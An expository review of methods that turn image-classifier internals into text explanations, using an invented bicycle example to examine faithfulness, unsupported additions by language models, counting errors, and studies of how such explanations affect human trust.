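A template puts every list of concepts into the same sentence, even when the result is awkward. A language model can choose wording that suits the concepts, merge similar ones and mention where each one is in the picture. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, describe the same change across text generation, from templates and hand-written rules to prompted language models. They conclude that explanations from language models are more plausible than other kinds but are not guaranteed to be faithful. According to *Walk the Talk?* (2025), plausible but unfaithful explanations can make people overconfident in a model's decisions.

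Those warnings mostly concern language models that explain their own answers. Writing up an image classifier's units is a narrower task because other methods have already picked out the reasons, but the language model can still change those reasons as it writes.

### From ten units to a paragraph

The system that Wojciechowski and colleagues built covers the whole chain from units to prose. It works on an ordinary convolutional classifier without retraining it, in five steps:

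1. Run the image through the classifier, and use relevance propagation to find the ten units with the highest relevance for the predicted class.
2. Get a phrase for each unit from MILAN, which captions the training images that activate the unit most.
3. Divide the unit's activation map into a grid of three rows and three columns, and list the cells where the activation exceeds half of its maximum on this image.
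4. Put the class, the phrases and the positions into a structured record.
5. Have GPT-4 turn the record into text.

For the invented bicycle photograph, part of the record might look like this:

| Phrase for the unit | Positions |
|---|---|
| wheels | entire bottom |
| round objects | entire bottom |
| handlebars | top |
| text | bottom-left corner |

From this, GPT-4 might write that the model chose "bicycle" because it detected wheels and other round objects along the bottom of the image and handlebars at the top.

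The record contains no relevance scores, so GPT-4 can't tell whether the wheel unit supplied half of the class score or hardly more than the tenth unit on the list did. The positions are also less precise than they sound. To shorten the lists, a program replaces certain sets of cells with a single name. "Upper half" means the top two of the three rows and "lower half" means the bottom two, so something in the middle row can belong to both.

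In one published example, the network correctly classified a photograph as "lakeside". According to the explanation, the model "detected water in the lower half and the bottom-right corner", volcanoes and mountains in the upper half, walkways at the bottom, and "items with straight features". Water and mountains are sensible reasons for the label. The volcanoes probably come from a MILAN phrase for a unit that responds to mountains in general, and the straight features could refer to almost anything.

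### What the language model leaves out

The prompt tells GPT-4 to decide which phrases don't fit the predicted class and leave them out, giving the example of "animal heads" for the class "dentist". GPT-4 should keep phrases with an indirect connection to the class, such as "fountain" for "sea", since both involve water. The prompt also tells GPT-4 never to mention the phrases it discarded.

GPT-4 removes some of the ten units in the record because they seem out of place. This makes the explanation more plausible but less faithful, because all ten contributed strongly to the class score. For example, if the bicycle pictures in the training set came from a shop that prints its name in the corner, the unit that detects text could be the most important one in the record. If GPT-4 removed it, the reader would never learn of it.

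The instruction is reasonable, since MILAN often gets a phrase wrong. The sample record in the prompt, also for a lakeside, includes a unit for "Dogs and guinea pig", which is more likely to be a bad label than a real reason. But GPT-4 receives only the class name, the phrases and the positions, so it cannot distinguish a wrong label from a correct label for a strange reason. Testing the unit on new images could distinguish them. An easier improvement would be to let GPT-4 add a sentence such as "two other units contributed, but their labels don't seem to fit".

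### What the language model adds

For a picture classified as "volcano", the explanation mentions "a gusher of water, which could be interpreted as lava". The classifier has no step that interprets water as lava. GPT-4 seems to have used the fact that volcanoes produce lava to reconcile MILAN's odd phrase with the class. This interpretation may be right if the unit responds to anything that gushes and MILAN's phrase was too narrow, but nobody had checked. Similarly, the explanation for a coral reef adds that similar colour patterns are common in reef environments. This is true of reefs, but nothing in the record indicates that the classifier relied on it. In the bicycle example, GPT-4 could easily turn "wheels" into "two wheels", although the record doesn't include a count.

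To measure how often this happens, Wojciechowski and colleagues showed non-expert raters the records and the finished texts, without the images. They repeated the test with an open model, Llama 3 70B. The table gives the share of texts for which raters answered yes.

| Question | GPT-4 | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Does the text contain information that isn't in the record? | 8% | 46% |
| Does it omit important information from the record? | 44% | 64% |
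| Is it linguistically correct? | 96% | 86% |
| Does it combine positions correctly? | 82% | 82% |
| Is it acceptable overall? | 58% | 58% |

Raters found GPT-4's and Llama's texts acceptable equally often, even though Llama's were nearly six times as likely to contain unsupported additions. Wojciechowski and colleagues suggest that some raters penalised omissions too heavily. That explains why GPT-4's score is low but not why Llama's is no lower, since Llama also omitted more. People's overall verdict on such a text seems to be a poor guide to whether it matches the record.

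Both language models are now several generations old. A current one would probably add less by mistake, but it would follow the instruction to drop odd phrases at least as well, so better models won't prevent those omissions.

### Fluent text compared with a template

A template never adds anything to its list, so its rate of unsupported additions is zero. Its omissions also follow a simple rule. If it lists the five strongest concepts and "text" isn't among them, the reader can infer that text contributed less than those five. An omission from GPT-4's explanation doesn't support that inference, because GPT-4 may have dropped text for not seeming to fit a bicycle.

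The language model solves several problems that templates have. For a picture of a wall clock, GPT-4 combined units for clocks and gauges, round objects, and black and white objects into one readable clause. It can also fit the grammar to each concept and group units that were active in the same place. However, these more fluent explanations are long. The one for the wall clock also mentions an "indent in an hourglass shape", a phrase that appears in the explanation for a cradle too and helps little to explain either image.

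One could combine the two approaches. A program would choose the concepts by their contributions, as for a template, and the language model would only put them into words. A second program could then check that the text mentions every chosen concept and no others. This check would catch the lava, but not a wrong phrase already in the record.

### Do people find the explanations convincing?

Wojciechowski and colleagues recruited five non-experts and five researchers who had published on explainable AI. Each participant rated 30 explanations on a scale from 1 to 5. Some came from the pipeline, some from the captioning model Show, Attend and Tell, and some from NLX-GPT, which answers questions about pictures and explains its answers.

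| Average rating | Captions | NLX-GPT | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent | 4.17 | 3.46 | 4.17 |
| Easy to understand | 4.32 | 3.65 | 3.71 |
| Convincing | 2.08 | 2.25 | 3.07 |
| Gives insight into the decision | 1.94 | 2.21 | 3.17 |
| Overall quality | 2.03 | 2.21 | 3.00 |

Raters found the pipeline's explanations more convincing than the others, but scored them only around the middle of the scale. Experts found them more convincing (3.44) than non-experts did (2.70), although the method is meant to help non-experts. The exact figures aren't very reliable, because there were only ten raters and their agreement was moderate (0.53 on a measure where 1 is perfect).

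The methods used for comparison were also weak. For the picture classified as a cradle, the captioning model's output described a black and white photo of a guitar case, and NLX-GPT's explanation was that the picture showed a bathroom because it had a sink and a toilet. Almost any text about cradles would be a more convincing explanation of the class "cradle". Neither method had access to the classifier's units, and NLX-GPT was explaining its own answer, not the classifier's.

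### Do they identify what the classifier used?

Three further experiments tested the explanations' faithfulness by altering the image or the network. In the first, annotators read an explanation and used white rectangles to cover the parts of the image it mentioned, up to half of the image. In the second, they left only those parts visible. In the third, they used the explanation to choose up to five units from a list of MILAN phrases, and Wojciechowski and colleagues masked those units in the network. The table shows how often the predicted class changed and, in brackets, the average drop in its probability.

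| Intervention | Captions | NLX-GPT | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering the parts mentioned | 50% (0.26) | 60% (0.30) | 88% (0.46) |
| Leaving only those parts visible | 80% (0.38) | 84% (0.40) | 66% (0.26) |
| Masking the chosen units | 20% (0.06) | 19% (0.07) | 66% (0.34) |

If an explanation names the regions that matter, the prediction should change often when those regions are covered and rarely when everything else is covered. The pipeline did best on both tests. However, its explanations are longer and name more places, so annotators probably covered more of the image in the first test and left more of it visible in the second. A larger area would improve both results even if the regions were chosen at random. Covering random regions of the same size would show how much of the advantage is due to area.

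The prediction still changed in 66% of cases when everything the explanation mentioned was visible. Either the mentioned regions were often not enough for the classification, or the white rectangles themselves disrupted the classification.

Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, make a different objection to covering regions. Annotators will cover nearly the same pixels for "snake body" as for "scaly texture", so the test can't show which of the two was the reason for the classification. It also can't be used for concepts that consist of a relationship between things, because there is no region to cover.

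Masking the units avoids both problems and gives the best evidence for the pipeline. People who had read the explanations could pick out units that the classification depended on. More predictions changed as the researchers masked more of these chosen units. With the other two methods, masking the first unit had a small effect and masking further units had almost none.

But this test also favours the pipeline, because its explanations reword MILAN phrases and the annotators chose from a list of MILAN phrases, so they could often match the words. They had nothing to match in a caption about a guitar case. A fairer comparison would use text that GPT-4 writes from the class name alone. Anyone who knows that the class is "lakeside" would look for units labelled "water", and such guesses must account for some of the 66%. Wojciechowski and colleagues suspect that these obvious units explain why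 masking the first unit has only a small effect in the other methods.

They also added random noise to images and compared the explanations before and after using BLEU, which measures shared word sequences on a scale from 0 to 100. With a little noise, the score was 41.3. With four times as much, the predicted class changed for 81% of the images and the score fell to 30.9, close to the 26.0 for explanations of different classes. This is reassuring because an explanation should change when the prediction does, but texts written from the class name alone would also change.

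All these results come from one small network, a ResNet-18 that correctly classified only 41.4% of the ImageNet validation images. A network that is often unsure may change its answer more easily than a more accurate one. The researchers acknowledge that faithfulness also depends on MILAN's phrases and on relevance propagation, both of which are sometimes wrong. Replacing MILAN with a newer labelling method, such as the one from Zaigrajew and colleagues, would be an easy upgrade.

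### TextCAM

A record of phrases has a further weakness, which is that each unit must be reduced to a phrase before anyone knows what the units add up to. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TextCAM*, postpone the choice of words to the end. They first give each unit a meaning in the form of a direction in CLIP's embedding space:

1. For each unit, collect the training images with the highest average activation and an equal number with the lowest.
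2. Convert both groups into CLIP embeddings and find the direction $p_j$ that separates them best. Linear discriminant analysis does this by looking for a direction along which the groups are far apart and each group is tightly bunched.
3. For the image to be explained, multiply each unit's direction by its activation $a_j$ and its weight $w_j^c$ for the class, and add up the results:

$$T_c = \sum_j w_j^c\, a_j\, p_j$$

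4. Choose a few words whose embeddings, in a weighted sum, come close to $T_c$. Penalties discourage long lists and near-synonyms.

Every unit, including those that no single word fits, influences the words in proportion to its contribution to the class score, $w_j^c a_j$.

A simplified version of the bicycle example shows why that is useful. Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, one for "wheel" and one for "thin frame". The wheel unit's direction is (1, 0), and the unnamed unit's is (0.6, 0.8). Their contributions to the bicycle score were 2.70 and 1.75, which gives

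$$2.70 \times (1, 0) + 1.75 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (3.75,\ 1.40),$$

so "wheel" comes first. Their contributions to the margin over "motorbike" were 0.15 and 1.50, which gives

$$0.15 \times (1, 0) + 1.50 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (1.05,\ 1.20).$$

Now "thin frame" comes first. A template would have had to leave this unit out.

Adding directions can also produce a word that fits none of the units. A unit for horses and a unit for stripes might add up to "zebra", even if the network has no unit for zebras and the stripes belong to a fence. To help readers notice this, TextCAM can divide the units into groups, one for each chosen word, and draw a heat map for each. For an American egret, the maps for "gangly", "feathered" and "long-necked" highlighted different parts of the bird.

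### How well TextCAM's words fit

The clearest test used CLEVR, a set of computer-generated pictures of simple objects. Zhao and colleagues trained two classifiers on the same image features, one to distinguish cubes from balls and the other to distinguish red from blue. For a picture of a blue cube, the two heat maps were nearly identical because both highlighted the cube, but TextCAM's top word was "cube" for the first classifier and "blue" for the second. The top word was correct in all 100 test pictures for each classifier, even when the pictures also contained yellow cylinders.

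TextCAM's words depend on the classifier, whereas a caption of the picture would be the same for both classifiers. But the list had only six words, and the correct word was always the name of the predicted class, so a program that printed the class name would also score 100%. The test shows that TextCAM can distinguish two uses of the same features, but not that it can find an unexpected reason.

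Another experiment used a classifier with a hidden bias. In its training pictures, 90% of the cubes were blue, 90% of the balls were red and 90% of the cylinders were yellow. Zhao and colleagues set to zero the 175 of the network's 2,048 units that were most useful for recognising colour. Accuracy on pictures with balanced colours rose from 75.7% to 84.3%, and TextCAM's words shifted from colours towards shapes.

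They present this as debiasing guided by TextCAM, but a separate classifier trained on colour labels selected the units. The change also may not have removed much of the bias. On pictures with the same bias as the training set, accuracy rose almost as much as on balanced pictures, from 87.7% to 95.3%, so the gap between the two only narrowed from 12 percentage points to 11. If the network had stopped relying on colour, the gap should have nearly closed. The shift in TextCAM's words therefore suggests a bigger change in the network's behaviour than the accuracy figures do.

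Zhao and colleagues also trained networks on different styles of picture and limited the vocabulary to 590 words for colours, shapes and textures. For networks trained on sketches and quick drawings, most of the top words described shapes, while a network trained on clip art had relatively more colour words. This is expected, but it could be due to the pictures rather than what the networks learned. TextCAM gets each unit's direction from CLIP embeddings of these same pictures, so colourless sketches would produce few colour words whatever the network had learned. Repeating the analysis on untrained networks would separate the two explanations.

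### Writing directly from a hidden state

Some systems train a language model to describe the classifier's internal state instead of naming its units. *Learned Visual Features to Textual Explanations* (Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2023) describes a small network, trained on 14 million captioned images, that translates the features of a vision transformer into input for a language model. To explain one image, the method generates 1,000 sentences and keeps the most frequent words.

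Taghanaki and colleagues tested the method on a classifier for cats and dogs. They added a red apple to every training picture of a cat and to the test pictures of both animals. "Apple" was among the frequent words for the cats but not for the dogs, although the apples were equally visible in both. They take this as evidence of faithfulness, and it does suggest that the words didn't just describe the picture.

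This result is strange, though, because a network that has learned to use apples as a sign of a cat should also detect an apple beside a dog. Either this network recognised apples only together with cats, or the translation omitted them. The method also uses all the features regardless of how much each contributed to the class, so at best it shows what the network detected, which may include things it didn't use to classify the image.

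In *CAuSE*, Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) try to force the explanation to depend on the classifier's decision. Their classifiers take a picture and a text, for example to judge whether a meme is offensive. GPT-2, a small language model, receives the classifier's hidden state and learns to write explanations from examples, most of them written by people. At the same time, a copy of the classifier's final layers has to recover the classifier's answer from GPT-2's output. The copy must also react as the original does when the researchers swap some of the neurons' values between two inputs.

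One classifier answered "yes" when asked whether a picture showed a storm. GPT-2 with ordinary training produced the explanation that the answer was in the sky above the clouds, while CAuSE produced "yes because it is black and white". Bandyopadhyay and colleagues consider the second explanation less plausible but more faithful, because it reveals that the classifier may have used a shortcut. This would be valuable to know if true, and showing the classifier a colour version of the picture would be a simple way to check.

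The main measure of CAuSE's faithfulness doesn't settle such cases, because an explainer can get the answer right and still give the wrong reason. The measure checks whether the explainer's answer still matches the classifier's after a change to the hidden state that alters the classifier's answer. CAuSE scored higher than simpler training in ten of twelve combinations of classifier and dataset. In addition, the copied layers take as input GPT-2's scores for every word in its vocabulary, summed over the whole sentence, rather than the finished sentence. These scores can carry information about the answer that never appears in the text.

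CAuSE's explanations also resembled human ones less. In one case, a measure of word overlap fell from 0.45 to 0.07. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off between faithfulness and plausibility. This trade-off probably exists, since a classifier's real reasons can be odd, but nonsense would also overlap little with human explanations.

### Choosing phrases by their effect on the score

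Several systems from 2025 and 2026 explain a single prediction with short phrases instead of full sentences. A language model generates phrases that suit the class, and the system selects among them using the classifier's features. This limits the language model's influence on the explanation.

The hard part is connecting a phrase to the classifier's decision. In a 2025 example from Yamauchi and colleagues, a method that looked for phrases matching the whole picture explained the class "person" with "sedan shape", "dashboard" and "steering wheel", because the person was near a car. Their own method, which draws an image from the six strongest units, gave "hairstyle", "hair" and "facial expression".

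Their 2026 method, FaithTrace, measures the effect of a phrase more directly. It learns a mapping from the classifier's features to CLIP's embeddings, then works out the direction $\hat v_t$ in which the features would have to move to match phrase $t$ better. The phrase's score is the rate at which the class score rises in that direction:

$$I_t = \nabla g_c(z) \cdot \hat v_t$$

Here $z$ is the list of the image's features and $g_c$ computes the score for class $c$. FaithTrace ranks 130 candidate phrases this way and keeps the highest.

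In one test picture, a network mistook a jay for a little blue heron. The two older methods gave the explanations "bird in motion" and "foraging behavior", which would suit most birds. FaithTrace gave "wetland habitat", which is a plausible explanation of the mistake because most training pictures of little blue herons show wetlands, though replacing the background would be a better test.

The numerical comparison is less informative, because it scores phrases with the same quantity that FaithTrace uses to select them. For a ResNet-50, only 3.6% of FaithTrace's top phrases pointed in a direction that lowered the class score, compared with 25.4% for the 2025 method. The result for phrases picked at random from the candidates is more interesting, because 85.5% of them lowered the score even though a language model and a vision-language model had proposed them as fitting the class or the picture.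 So a phrase that sounds like a good reason for a class usually wouldn't push this classifier towards it.

That figure doesn't prove that the classifier ignores those features. Moving the features towards "feathers" may make the image look more like birds in general and less like one species, even if feathers helped to identify it. The score could also favour "bell" for a bicycle without one, as a ranking by gradient alone could.

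Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, produce a list that is closer to the record in the pipeline, with a location and a percentage for each concept. A language model proposes 25 concepts for a class, and CLIP estimates how well each one fits each position in a set of images. The method then learns a pattern of units for each concept, such that the concepts together reproduce the classifier's activations:

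$$A \approx S W^\top$$

Each row of $A$ holds the units' activations at one position, $S$ holds CLIP's estimates, and $W$ holds the patterns. During learning, $S$ stays fixed, which ties each pattern to a name. For a new image, the method keeps the patterns fixed and works out how much of each one the activations contain. For an image of an electric guitar, the resulting list included "maple neck", "fretted scale" and "tuning pegs", each at the right place.

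Akash and colleagues tested the concepts by adding them back to the features or removing them, starting with the most important. On ImageNet, their method scored 0.973 for adding and 0.902 for removing, where higher is better. FACE, the best method that doesn't name its concepts, scored 0.952 and 0.939. By these tests, naming the concepts therefore made the explanations little or no less faithful.

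However, the tests evaluate the patterns of units, not the words used to name them. The network may well rely on the neck of the guitar, but "maple" probably reflects what the language model knows about guitars. The pattern would score much the same if it were named "wooden neck". The percentages are shares of the reproduced activations, not of the class score, so pavement could have a large percentage in the bicycle photograph even if it did nothing to distinguish the bicycle from a motorbike.

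A few features can sometimes hold most of the information a decision needs. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026), a vision-language model described the features that an autoencoder had found in a medical imaging model. Ten of these features recovered 87.8% of the performance on later tasks. The system describes features but doesn't write reasons for individual predictions, although ten described features are about as many as Wojciechowski and colleagues put into a record for GPT-4.

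## What the finished sentence claims and what supports it

"This is a bicycle because it has two wheels" describes a photograph, but the evidence from units is about a network. Some parts of the sentence are easy to restate as claims about the network, and others can hardly be restated that way at all.

### "Wheels"

The word comes from a label, which may be too broad or too narrow, or may name only one of several things that activate the unit. In the earlier example, half of the invented wheel unit's mask lay on wheels and a fifth on plates. Someone explaining a photograph of a street would still write "wheels", because streets contain few plates. That guess is sensible, but it comes from looking at the photograph, since the unit could have been just as active on a plate.

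An experiment on the photograph itself gives better support. Lee and colleagues distinguish methods that compare a unit's activity with a concept from methods that intervene, for instance by changing the input and recording the unit's response. If painting over the wheels makes the unit inactive but painting over the frame does not, then the wheels, or some property of them such as roundness, activated it in this image. The label then only has to be right for one image, which is much easier than being right for a whole probe dataset.

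### "It has"

A unit can be active even when its concept is absent from the photograph. Wojciechowski and colleagues' pipeline writes that the model "detected" water, which allows for such mistakes better than "has" does. But "detected" still suggests that water was there, just as nobody would say that a smoke alarm detected smoke in a room without any. The safest wording is that a unit which usually responds to water was active.

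The word "it" adds the claim that the wheels belong to the bicycle. Suppose a car is parked behind the bicycle, and 1.0 of the wheel unit's activation of 3.0 comes from the car's wheels. The unit still contributes 2.70 to the bicycle score, but 0.90 of that comes from the car. Comparing the activation map with the bicycle's outline could reveal this, but the classifier doesn't make that comparison, because pooling adds up the whole map.

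### "Two"

Pooling also loses the number of objects. Here are three invented photographs that give the wheel unit the same pooled activation:

| Photograph | Active positions | Value at each position | Pooled activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large wheel | 12 | 0.25 | 3.0 |
| Two small wheels | 6 + 6 | 0.25 | 3.0 |
| One small wheel, seen very clearly | 6 | 0.50 | 3.0 |

The wheel unit adds 2.70 to the bicycle score in each case, so it could raise that score as much for a unicycle with a large wheel as for a bicycle.

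To count the wheels, a program has to go back to the map before pooling, keep the positions above a threshold and count the separate patches. This gives counts of one, two and one for the photographs in the table. It will fail when the wheels overlap, as they do when a bicycle faces the camera, or when the map is too coarse to separate two nearby wheels. A separate object detector would probably count better.

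A correct count doesn't by itself make "two" a reason for the classification, because the program worked out the number afterward. The number could be a reason if some other unit responded to pairs of wheels, which is possible because a deep unit can cover a large part of the image. One could test this by replacing the two wheels with a single larger one that activates the wheel unit equally, and checking whether the bicycle score changes.

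If a language model writes the sentence, it may supply "two" from general knowledge. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) tested whether vision-language models count what a picture shows. They generated 554 pairs of pictures, each with one ordinary picture and one showing an unusual number of some part, such as a car with six wheels. People answered correctly for 98.9% of the ordinary pictures and 97.5% of the altered ones. The 16 models tested averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. In 77% of their errors on altered pictures, the models gave the usual number for that object.

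The models wrongly gave the usual number of parts for about two thirds of the pictures with parts removed, but for 22% to 36% of those with parts added. A model could therefore easily describe a bicycle missing its front wheel as having "two wheels". Telling the models that some pictures were altered raised accuracy on those pictures by only 4.3 percentage points, and letting four of them reason before answering raised it by 3.8.

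Progress on counting has been slow by the standards of the field. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), five models shown animals with an extra leg counted the legs correctly about 2% of the time. In *BaseRSI* (2026), closed models still answered "two" in all 21 runs for a large bird drawn with three legs. The easiest solution is to prevent the model that writes the sentence from using any number that isn't in its input.

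### "Because"

Read causally, the sentence claims that the wheels activated the unit and that the unit raised the bicycle score. Measuring the unit's contribution or ablating it establishes only the second claim. Painting over the wheels tests both claims at once, but it can also affect other units.

Suppose that painting over the wheels makes the wheel unit inactive and also lowers the unnamed unit's activation from 2.5 to 1.5. The bicycle score then falls from 6.50 to 3.10 and the motorbike score from 5.70 to 3.05, which reduces the margin between them from 0.80 to 0.05. Switching off only the wheel unit leaves a margin of 0.65. The wheels in the photograph therefore mattered more than the wheel unit did, and a sentence based on that unit's contribution would understate their effect.

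Readers may also take "because" to mean that the network would have classified the image differently without the wheels. In the earlier ablations, the network still classified the image as "bicycle" without the wheel unit, so this reading is false for that unit.

The sentence could also mean that wheels were enough. With every other unit switched off, the bicycle score is 2.70 and the motorbike score is 2.55, so the wheel unit alone barely produces the right answer. But this result depends on the list of classes. If we add a class "car" with a wheel weight of 1.0 and a weight of zero for the other units, it scores 3.0 on the full photograph and loses to bicycle's 6.5, but it wins when only the wheel unit is active. Wheels are then neither necessary nor sufficient, and they hardly distinguish a bicycle from a motorbike. They still made the largest contribution to the bicycle score, which supports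 "partly because" but no stronger claim.

### Can a unit have a concept at all?

Some philosophers object to an earlier step, the claim that a unit stands for a concept. *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) raises two difficulties. The first is the "bad lot" argument, which Bas van Fraassen made about scientific theories. The best explanation in a limited set may still be false, because the true one may not be in the set. Network Dissection chooses labels from a fixed list, so its best label can be wrong for the same reason.

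Testing labels on new images is a good way to check whether they do more than beat the other candidates. Most of the labels from Concept Induction failed such a test. Passing shows how well a label works, though it does not rule out a better one.

The other difficulty is the indeterminacy of reference, which Räz takes from W. V. Quine. In Quine's example, a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past, and cannot tell whether the word means a rabbit or a collection of rabbit parts. In Räz's version, a network may respond to a shiny tube with horizontal bars where people see a plane. The wheel unit might similarly respond to rings with spokes, or to round things that touch the ground.

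Räz suggests combining methods that could fail in different ways. For example, one method generates the image that activates a unit most, and another learns from example pictures which direction in a layer's activation space corresponds to "wheel". If the two agree, that is some evidence that both are right. Räz also suggests using synthetic pictures with labelled intermediate concepts, since these can separate things that usually occur together, such as roundness and spokes.

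Combining labelling methods helps only if they are independent. Many recent methods use CLIP or synthetic pictures, so they may agree because they share a mistake. Synthetic pictures seem a stronger remedy than combining methods. They can't settle Quine's puzzle of whether a word means "rabbit" or "rabbit parts", because every picture of a rabbit shows both. That hardly matters here, because if no picture can separate two labels, choosing the wrong one won't mislead anyone about how the classifier treats pictures.

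Freiesleben, in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, sets two conditions for saying that part of a model represents a concept. The part must be active when the concept is present, and removing or changing the part must remove or change the concept's effect on the prediction. Freiesleben argues that single units mostly fail both. Besides the low IoU scores, up to 37 units in a ResNet match "airplane", and removing one unit typically reduces performance on a class by only about 8%.

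These conditions are reasonable, and they match the two causal links that "because" needs. But they apply to any part of a model, including a group of units. Ablating 20 units nearly destroyed a network's ability to recognise ski resorts, which suggests that groups can meet the second condition where single units do not. This result doesn't quite answer Freiesleben, because the researchers chose those units for their effect on ski resorts, not for sharing a label. Freiesleben expects that removing all 37 airplane units would probably make little difference to airplane detection. Someone could check this directly, and ablating all the wheel units would test the bicycle sentence better than ablating one of them.

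Florian Boge's deeper objection, which Freiesleben also describes, is that networks learn "functional concept proxies", which stand in for a concept in some contexts without capturing its meaning or its relations to other concepts. A person who knows what a wheel is knows that it turns on an axle, but the wheel unit's label doesn't imply that the network has learned this.

A proxy for a concept is enough for an explanation. Räz deliberately uses an undemanding account in which having a concept requires certain abilities but no mental states. The finished sentence requires even less, only that a unit responds to wheels and affects the score. The objection is still a reason to write "responds to wheels" rather than "knows that it has wheels", which encourages readers to assume that the network has more than a proxy.

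### Do explanations help people judge a classifier?

Researchers also test how explanations affect the people who read them, because a true explanation can still be useless and a false one can be persuasive. These tests have to distinguish the ability to predict the model's answer from the ability to classify the image correctly. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), a study of explanations for bird classifiers, counts a participant as having predicted the model's answer when both choose the same class, even if that class is wrong. Someone who identifies the bird correctly may therefore fail this test when the model makes a mistake.

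The largest recent experiments on concepts measured how well people did a task with a model's help. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) had 363 people sort emails into fraudulent and legitimate ones, and 342 people tell two species of sparrow apart. Some participants worked alone. The others saw a model's answer, which was right for 80% of the items, and some of them also saw which of six concepts the model had detected. One group could change those concepts and see the answer update.

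| Help given | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| The model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and adjustable concepts | 83% | 83% |

Showing people the concepts along with the answer helped little more than showing the answer alone, and the overall differences between these groups were not significant. But when the model got an email wrong, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the answer. With the sparrows, concepts did not significantly help people avoid the model's wrong answers.

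About a third of the people who could adjust the concepts never did. Among those who did, accuracy on sparrows was 86%, significantly higher than with the answer alone. This may be because more careful people are more likely to use the controls, although the same comparison showed no benefit for emails. Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts help when people are unsure of the answer, can easily see whether a concept is present, and interact with the model. Wheels and handlebars would meet the second condition, but the first would rarely hold because few people need help recognising a bicycle.

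Written explanations carry a clearer risk. In *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), 85 doctors and medical students judged findings on chest X-rays with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The advice came alone, with a heat map, with a written explanation, or with both. When the advice was wrong, participants given only the written explanation were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those given only the heat map, and 7.3 points less accurate than those given both. Participants still ranked the written explanation highest.

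Text explanations misled people most when the advice was wrong but the explanation contained relatively accurate medical information. People who saw such text were 10.1% more likely to agree with the advice than people who saw no explanation. The bicycle sentence could mislead in the same way, since "it has two wheels" is also true of a motorbike that the network has misclassified as a bicycle. The good results for text combined with a heat map are a reason to print the unit's activation map beside the sentence.

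Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, found something similar with difficult science and mathematics problems. Participants judged whether an AI's answers were correct, and half of the answers were. The last two columns below follow from the paper's accuracy figures.

| What people saw | Judged correctly | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
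|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 53.8% | 61% | 53% |
| Argument for the answer | 58.3% | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 60.4% | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues describe one-sided explanations as persuasive but not informative. That seems slightly too harsh, because acceptance of right answers rose by 14 points and acceptance of wrong ones by only five. With 25 people per group and four wrong answers each, five points is about five judgements. Two-sided explanations still look better, and a program could easily produce one for the bicycle: wheels and handlebars counted for "bicycle", and an engine-like pattern counted against it.

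People may also fail to object when an explanation reveals a bad reason. In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) asked 59 people to rate a simulated AI that judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger. Each explanation consisted of five other pictures that supposedly activated the AI in a similar way. If all five had the same background as the original, the AI was apparently relying on the background, which was irrelevant to the danger. Participants had heard in advance that too much similarity can be a warning sign. Even so, 40 rated the AI about equally whether the background stayed the same or varied, 14 preferred it to stay the same, and only five preferred it to vary.

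An earlier experiment in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (Müller, 2025) had a similar result. Its 33 participants gave no more credit to explanations that sensibly generalised over people's actions than to ones that showed the wrong action throughout. A sentence might work better than pictures here, since "because of the pavement" states the odd reason outright, while a repeated background is easy to overlook.

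The sentence's tone also matters. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) inserted errors into the written reasoning of vision-language models about moral scenarios and showed it to 800 people. Participants tended to trust the reasoning when they agreed with its conclusion, even when it was flawed, and a confident tone made them check it less carefully. A plain "because" sounds confident, so "partly because", which is more accurate, may also lead readers to check the explanation more carefully.

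Explanations may mislead people less often when they are based on the model's own scores. In *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), 32 people judged explanations of whether a product was defective. A response counted as misleading if the person found the explanation helpful but reached the wrong verdict. This happened in 3.1% of responses to explanations based on concept scores, the lowest rate of the three systems. The other two systems used vision-language models to write their explanations.

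A different remedy is to grade each explanation before anyone relies on it. He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Believing without Seeing*, compute two grades for explanations from vision-language models. Visual fidelity is the share of the details in the text that a second model confirms in the image. Contrastiveness measures how well the text singles out the chosen answer:

$$\text{contrastiveness} = \frac{P(\text{text implies the chosen answer})}{\sum_{a} P(\text{text implies answer } a)}$$

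If "it has two wheels" implies "bicycle" and "motorbike" with a probability of 0.4 each and "horse" with 0, its contrastiveness is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Mentioning pedals would raise the score.

When He and colleagues showed people the product of the two grades, those people became 11.1 percentage points better at telling right answers from wrong ones without seeing the image, and the rate at which they believed wrong answers fell by 15.4 points. But neither grade measures the model's internal workings, so an unfaithful explanation can score well. The fidelity check could also wrongly pass "two wheels" for a damaged bicycle, because the second model may have the same trouble counting.

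### Training units to carry given names

Most of the trouble so far comes from naming units after training. The concept bottleneck models described earlier have their names chosen first. An encoder scores the concepts, and a predictor computes the class from those scores. The training images need labels for the concepts as well as the classes. Researchers can train the two parts separately, one after the other, or together.

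With such a model, the architecture justifies the word "because". Every contribution to the bicycle score comes from a named concept, so there are no unnamed units for the explanation to omit. Anyone can set "wheels" to zero and see whether the answer changes. Bogani and colleagues' participants did this when they adjusted concepts.

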